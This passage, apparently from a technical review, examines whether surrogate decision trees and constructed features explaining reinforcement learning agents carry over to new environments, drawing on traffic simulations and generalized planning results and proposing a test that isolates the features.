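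It is also enough for someone who wants to replace the network with the tree in the same environment. The tree then acts on its own features, so those features cause its actions even if the network used different ones. Editing an INTERPRETER program leaves the original network unchanged, but it works because the edited program plays the game itself.

A feature that predicts the agent's actions is not enough for anyone who wants to repair the network, forecast its behavior after its surroundings change, or explain a crash. It is least adequate for showing that the agent ignores something. For example, a tree that tests only the deceleration of the vehicle ahead should not reassure an inspector who needs to know whether a car would still brake if that vehicle's brake lights were broken. The tree will look the same whether or not the car depends on the lights, so the inspector has to switch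 them off and see whether the car still brakes.

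## Testing whether features carry over to other environments

A tree that describes an agent well on one road may describe it badly on another. A threshold may no longer fit, which is easy to repair. Or the new road may have a roundabout that no feature in the tree measures, so the designer has to revisit the choice of operators. Before testing for transfer, it helps to decide which part of the work should carry over.

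### Four things that can carry over

| What carries over | Kept from the first environment | Redone in the second | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| operators | functions such as "next vehicle ahead" and subtraction | the feature list, the selection and the tree | a tree of similar size reaches similar fidelity |
| feature definitions | formulas such as "gap to the car ahead" | the tree | the new tree beats one of the same size on raw variables |
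| the tree | formulas, tests and thresholds | nothing | fidelity stays about as high as before |
| the reader's understanding | what a person learned from the first tree | nothing | the person correctly predicts the agent's actions |

If a whole tree works unchanged in a new environment, its features and operators must work there too, but good operators don't guarantee that the old tree will still fit. A reader's understanding can carry over even when the tree doesn't. Someone who learned that the agent "brakes when it gets too close" can still make decent predictions after the threshold moves from 20 metres to 40, unlike someone who memorised "20 metres". None of the four user studies described earlier moved participants to a second environment, so there is no evidence on whether this happens with constructed features.

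The researcher also has to decide which agent to explain in the second environment. If it is the original agent, a faithful tree should fail where the agent fails. For example, a tree that imitates one of the Pong agents that collapsed against a "lazy" opponent should collapse too, and a high return would suggest that the tree is unfaithful. If it is a new agent trained in the second environment, it may learn to respond to different things, so the old features can fail even if they described the first agent accurately.

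### Training on one track and driving on five

Bewley and colleagues trained most of their traffic trees on data from all five track layouts. They trained others on only the smallest layout (A) or the largest (D), then tested these on all five. The trees trained on D generalised well, while those trained on A generalised poorly. Bewley and colleagues also tried using the trees from A to control the vehicles, and call them "utterly unable" to do the job.

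A heat map shows the separate scores for tracks A and D. By contrast, even heavily pruned trees trained on all five tracks averaged over 95% accuracy and rarely failed. Bewley and colleagues attribute the difference to track A having too little variety in how vehicles are arranged, which they say leaves important parts of the controllers' behaviour out of its data.

This is plausible, and it suggests that the operators were not the problem. "Next junction in front" has a value on any track with junctions, and the same operators gave good trees when the data came from all five tracks. The data from A probably gave too little evidence to choose among the features and place the thresholds. Traffic density may have contributed. The simulations used 11 vehicles on every track, so vehicles on the smallest one were closer together, and the data for fitting a tree there would have included few long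 gaps. Repeating the run on A with fewer vehicles would test this.

The experiment tests only whole trees. Nobody refitted a tree on another track using the features that CART picked on A, so we can't tell whether those features were wrong or only their thresholds. The experiment also uses only hand-coded controllers in one simulator, and it trains trees on only two of the five tracks, which covers eight of the 20 possible transfers from one track to another.

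As with track A, explanations from a small environment fitted larger ones less well in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), which studied agents trained by reinforcement learning and used logical rules instead of trees. The rules were learned in a small simulated warehouse and then checked against behaviour recorded in harder and larger ones. The activation rate, roughly how often the rules for an action apply, generally fell in the other warehouses, particularly those with a larger grid. The drop could mean that the rules use the wrong features, or that agents simply face different situations on a larger grid.

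### A threshold in metres and a threshold in seconds

Some features carry over better than others because of what they measure. For example, an agent might brake when it is less than 4 seconds from hitting the car ahead. This time to collision, $T$, is the gap $d$ divided by the closing speed $v$, so it is 4 seconds for a 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second and for a 40-metre gap closing at 10. If all speeds double, the test $T < 4$ still matches the agent exactly, but a tree that learned to brake at 20 metres when the closing speed was 5 metres per second would brake with only 2 seconds left.

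An invented example shows how easily this could go unnoticed. On the first road, closing speeds $v$ are spread evenly between 4 and 6 metres per second, and gaps $d$ between 0 and 40 metres. The agent starts to brake at a gap of $4v$, which is between 16 and 24 metres. The test $d < 20$ gives the wrong answer only when the gap lies between 20 metres and $4v$. That range is on average 2 metres wide, or 5% of the full 40. On the second road, both speeds and gaps are twice as large.

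| Test | Fidelity on first road | Second road, same threshold | Second road, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| gap under 20 metres | 95% | 75% | 95%, at 40 metres |
| time to collision under 4 seconds | 100% | 100% | none needed |

With the old threshold, every error on the second road is a case where the agent brakes and the tree doesn't. Refitting the threshold makes distance exactly as good a feature as it was on the first road. Anyone who tested only the unchanged tree would wrongly conclude that distance is a bad feature for this agent. The feature's definition carries over, but a reader has to learn a new threshold for each road.

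The right feature depends on what the agent responds to, which isn't always time to collision. The three hypothetical agents below all start to brake at 20 metres when the gap closes at 5 metres per second, but each brakes at a fixed value of a different quantity. The third uses the deceleration needed to match the speed of the car ahead before hitting it. If that car holds its speed, this is $v^2/(2d)$, where $v$ is the closing speed and $d$ is the gap.

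| What the agent keeps constant | Brakes at, closing at 5 m/s | Brakes at, closing at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| gap, 20 metres | 20 metres | 20 metres |
| time, 4 seconds | 20 metres | 40 metres |
| deceleration needed, 0.625 m/s² | 20 metres | 80 metres |

Distinguishing these agents requires data from more than one closing speed. A transfer test in an environment with different speeds provides this data, so it also helps to separate rival features.

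The ratio is undefined when both cars drive at the same speed and negative when the gap is growing. Writing the test as $d < 4v$ avoids the division and correctly leads to "keep speed" in both cases, as long as the gap is above zero. Tests with a threshold of zero are even safer. For example, the result of "my speed minus the speed of the car ahead is above zero" doesn't change when all speeds double, whatever the unit.

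### Features from small planning problems

Generalized planning provides the strongest evidence that constructed features can carry over. Its features mostly count objects or steps, and its rules contain no thresholds above zero that could become wrong for a larger problem.

Francès and colleagues built features from description-logic grammars, chose the cheapest set that could solve one to three small training problems, and tried the resulting policies on much larger problems. They covered nine domains, including these:

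| Domain | Task | Training | Larger problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | rearrange blocks into given towers | one problem, 5 blocks | 100 problems, 10 to 30 blocks |
| Miconic | take lift passengers to their floors | two problems, up to 4 passengers and 7 floors | 50 benchmark problems |
| Spanner | collect spanners in a one-way corridor, then tighten nuts | three problems | 30 competition problems |
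| Gripper | carry balls from room A to room B | one problem, 4 balls | all benchmark problems |

Training on Blocksworld took about 80 seconds of computing time. The policy uses three features that mean the same thing with 30 blocks as with five: the number of clear objects, the number of objects out of place, and the number of objects with everything below them in its final position.

Francès and colleagues also give proofs for the nine policies, which is a much stronger result than a successful test. A proof needs two facts. In every solvable state short of the goal, the rules must permit some move, and every permitted move must lower some quantity that can't fall forever. For Gripper, that quantity is a list of four numbers: balls in room A, balls the robot holds while in A, balls it holds while in B, and 1 if the robot is in B or 0 if not. With two balls, the first trip goes

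$$(2,0,0,0) \to (1,1,0,0) \to (1,0,1,1) \to (1,0,0,1) \to (1,0,0,0)$$

as the robot picks up a ball, moves to B, drops the ball and returns. Each list comes before the previous one in dictionary order, where the first number that differs decides. The second trip starts with $(0,1,0,0)$, which is lower again. Since the lists can't keep falling, the robot must eventually finish, and no step of the argument depends on how many balls there are.

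A proof like this covers larger problems of the same kind, but not different kinds of problem. In Spanner, one rule permits any move from an empty location that leaves the numbers of nuts and collected spanners unchanged, which in practice means the robot walks on. Francès and colleagues point out that the rule would fail if the robot had an action that did nothing, because it could then satisfy the rule by standing still forever. The policy would need new rules, although the features would be as good as before.

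The training problems also had to be varied enough. One problem was enough in domains where all problems of the same size have essentially the same structure. For Spanner, which has states from which the goal can't be reached, Francès and colleagues used three problems with the spanners in different places. The need for variety fits Bewley and colleagues' explanation for track A.

The form of the policy matters as well. Hofmann and Geffner tested two versions of their method with the same grammar. In the Tireworld domain, the version that forbids states solved only seven of 980 problems, while the version that forbids moves solved all 980. The second version was trained on problems with at most five objects, and the largest problem had 100. Hofmann and Geffner also proved policies correct for three domains, including one in which the largest training problem had seven objects and the largest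 test problem had 33.

### One grammar for 34 domains

In 2025, Bonet and Geffner applied one feature grammar to 34 planning domains. This is the closest thing to a test of whether operators carry over. Each domain had its own base features, such as "on" and "clear" in Blocksworld, and two groups of domains were also allowed longer formulas. In 20 domains, they found a policy that solved all the training problems. Three others ran out of time. In the remaining 11, the planner made a useful move that changed none of the features, so no rule based on those features could describe it. Bonet and Geffner believe that longer formulas would not help in most of these 11 domains, because the grammar can't express the features needed.

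Tree builders could also use this check. If an agent takes different actions in two states with identical feature values, no tree on those features can reproduce both decisions. Many such pairs in a new environment would mean that the features lack information needed to reproduce the policy. If no feature the operators can build distinguishes the states in these pairs, the designer needs new operators or new base features.

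Bonet and Geffner then tested 14 of their 20 policies on a total of 1,216 larger problems. For one Blocksworld task, they trained on problems with 10 blocks and tested on problems with 20 to 45.

| Result on larger problems | Domains |
|---|---|
| solved all of them without help | 10 |
| solved all of them, but sometimes needed a short search to find the next step | 3 |
| solved 41.7% of them | 1 |

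Only this Blocksworld task and two versions of a sliding-tile puzzle needed a search. Training for the puzzles used only 3 × 3 boards, and the trouble appeared only on boards of 4 × 4 or larger, so a test on slightly larger problems could have missed it.

These policies have a weaker guarantee than the ones from 2021. Bonet and Geffner prove that their policies never loop forever, on problems of any size, because the algorithm builds only policies with that property. But a policy can stop without reaching the goal, and they tested whether their policies reach it on larger problems without proving it in general.

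A policy's large size can be a sign of overfitting. For Sokoban, a game about pushing stones, the algorithm needed 15 features and 50 rules to solve eight problems on a 7 × 7 grid. Bonet and Geffner describe the result as highly overfitted, and the policy is missing from the larger tests. A surrogate tree that needs dozens of features for one small environment should also be suspected of overfitting.

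These results are for rule sets that planners and solvers produced, not trees fitted to learned agents. A planning method can choose any policy that solves the task, including one that stays simple at every problem size. A surrogate tree has to describe the policy the agent happened to learn, and the agent may behave quite differently with 30 blocks than with five. The planning results show that short formulas can keep their meaning as a problem grows, but not that a network will keep behaving as those formulas describe.

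### Claims about learning agents

Some reinforcement learning researchers also claim that features transfer, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of the features. In the 2018 workshop paper *Concept-Aware Feature Extraction for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Winder and desJardins built features by grouping objects that share attributes. In a state with a red chair, two blue chairs and a red backpack, the "red" group contains two objects and the "chair" group contains three. The agent has a weight for each combination of group and action, and adds up the weights to estimate how good an action is.

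Winder and desJardins's simplest task has a traffic light surrounded by cars of random colours. The agent must go on green and wait on red, ignoring the cars. They trained agents with six cars and then moved them to a task with 12 cars that was twice as long. The agents found the best policy for the new task within a few episodes. The largest weight was on the action "go" paired with the group "green light", which makes sense however many cars there are.

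In a harder task, the agent moves a coloured block into the matching closet. Agents with concept features took about twice as long as ordinary agents to learn the version with one block, but adapted faster to the version with two. However, they kept both their features and their learned weights, while the ordinary agents started from scratch, so the advantage could come from the features, the weights or the earlier practice. A third group that kept the features but reset the weights to zero would have separated these causes. Winder and desJardins call the results preliminary, and their model is a weighted sum, not a tree.

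According to *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models*, iTRACE generalises to unseen environments. But for each of the three environments, its developers generated a new feature list, new code and a new network to measure the features, then trained a new tree. They tested each tree only in the environment where it was trained, using new random seeds. The results show that one set of instructions can produce usable features in three environments, but not whether features built for one environment work in another.

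The instructions called for features that would also work in other environments with the same kind of interaction. This would be worth testing, because the instructions also required the code to give positions as a share of the image, so the values depend on how much road the image covers. If it covers 100 metres, a distance of 20 metres is 0.2. If the camera zooms out to cover 200 metres, the same distance becomes 0.1, and a threshold of 0.2 means 40 metres. Converting positions to metres before building the tree would avoid this problem.

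### A test that isolates the features

To find out whether feature definitions carry over, a researcher can freeze them and refit only the tree. For one agent and two environments, the test could go like this:

1. In the first environment, generate the features, fit a tree and record which features it uses.
2. Run the agent in the second environment. Set aside some whole episodes for testing and use the rest for training.
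3. Fit trees there with different sets of features, as in the table below, all with the same maximum number of leaves.
4. Compare their fidelity on the episodes set aside.

The figures here are invented:

| Tree in the second environment | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| old tree, unchanged | 75% |
| new tree, raw variables | 84% |
| new tree, random features from the same operators | 86% |
| new tree, old features | 94% |
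| new tree, features rebuilt from scratch | 96% |

The raw variables show what a tree can do without any construction, and the rebuilt features show what the operators can offer in the new environment. The share of the possible gain that the old features keep is

$$\frac{F_{\text{old}} - F_{\text{raw}}}{F_{\text{rebuilt}} - F_{\text{raw}}} = \frac{94 - 84}{96 - 84} \approx 83\%.$$

A negative share would mean that the old features are worse than the raw variables alone. The share is meaningless if rebuilt features are barely better than raw variables, since there is then little gain to keep. If the random features did as well as the old ones, the gain would come from the operators and not from the particular features that the first tree used.

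In this example, the feature definitions carried over well, but the old tree did not. If the old features had scored 85% and the rebuilt ones 96%, the operators would still be good and only the selection of features would be out of date. If the rebuilt features had also scored 85%, the likely causes would be a missing operator, a missing base feature or too low a leaf limit for this environment. Raising the limit would show whether it was the cause.

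Leaf counts make constructed features look better than they are, so the researcher should also report symbol counts or repeat the comparison with an equal number of symbols. Varying the amount of training data in the second environment would also be useful. With 100,000 recorded states, CART may easily find good features again in a list of 308. With 1,000 states, it will split on irrelevant features more often by chance, and a short list of old features could work better than the rebuilt ones. That would be a practical reason to reuse features even when they can be rebuilt.

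Features should be tested in several new environments, because even a million states from one new track only show how well the features work on that track. With five tracks, the researcher could fit features on each and test them on the other four, which gives 20 results. The report should include the worst result as well as the average. The environments should also differ in ways that might make the features fail, such as speed, traffic density and number of lanes. If a feature is undefined in one of them, as "next junction" would be on a road without junctions, that is a failure to transfer and should be included in the results.

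Hofmann and Geffner used a sensible procedure for building features that carry over to new problems. They started with the smallest problem and tried the policy on the next one. If it failed, they added that problem to the training set. The same procedure could work for tracks. But an environment that helped to choose the features can't also test them, so at least one should be held out until the end.

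Readers should also be tested in that last environment. People who have studied the old tree could predict what the agent will do there before seeing a new tree, and a second group who have studied a raw-variable tree could do the same for comparison. Their predictions should be scored against the agent's actions rather than the old tree's, because a reader who correctly guesses that a threshold has moved would otherwise lose marks.
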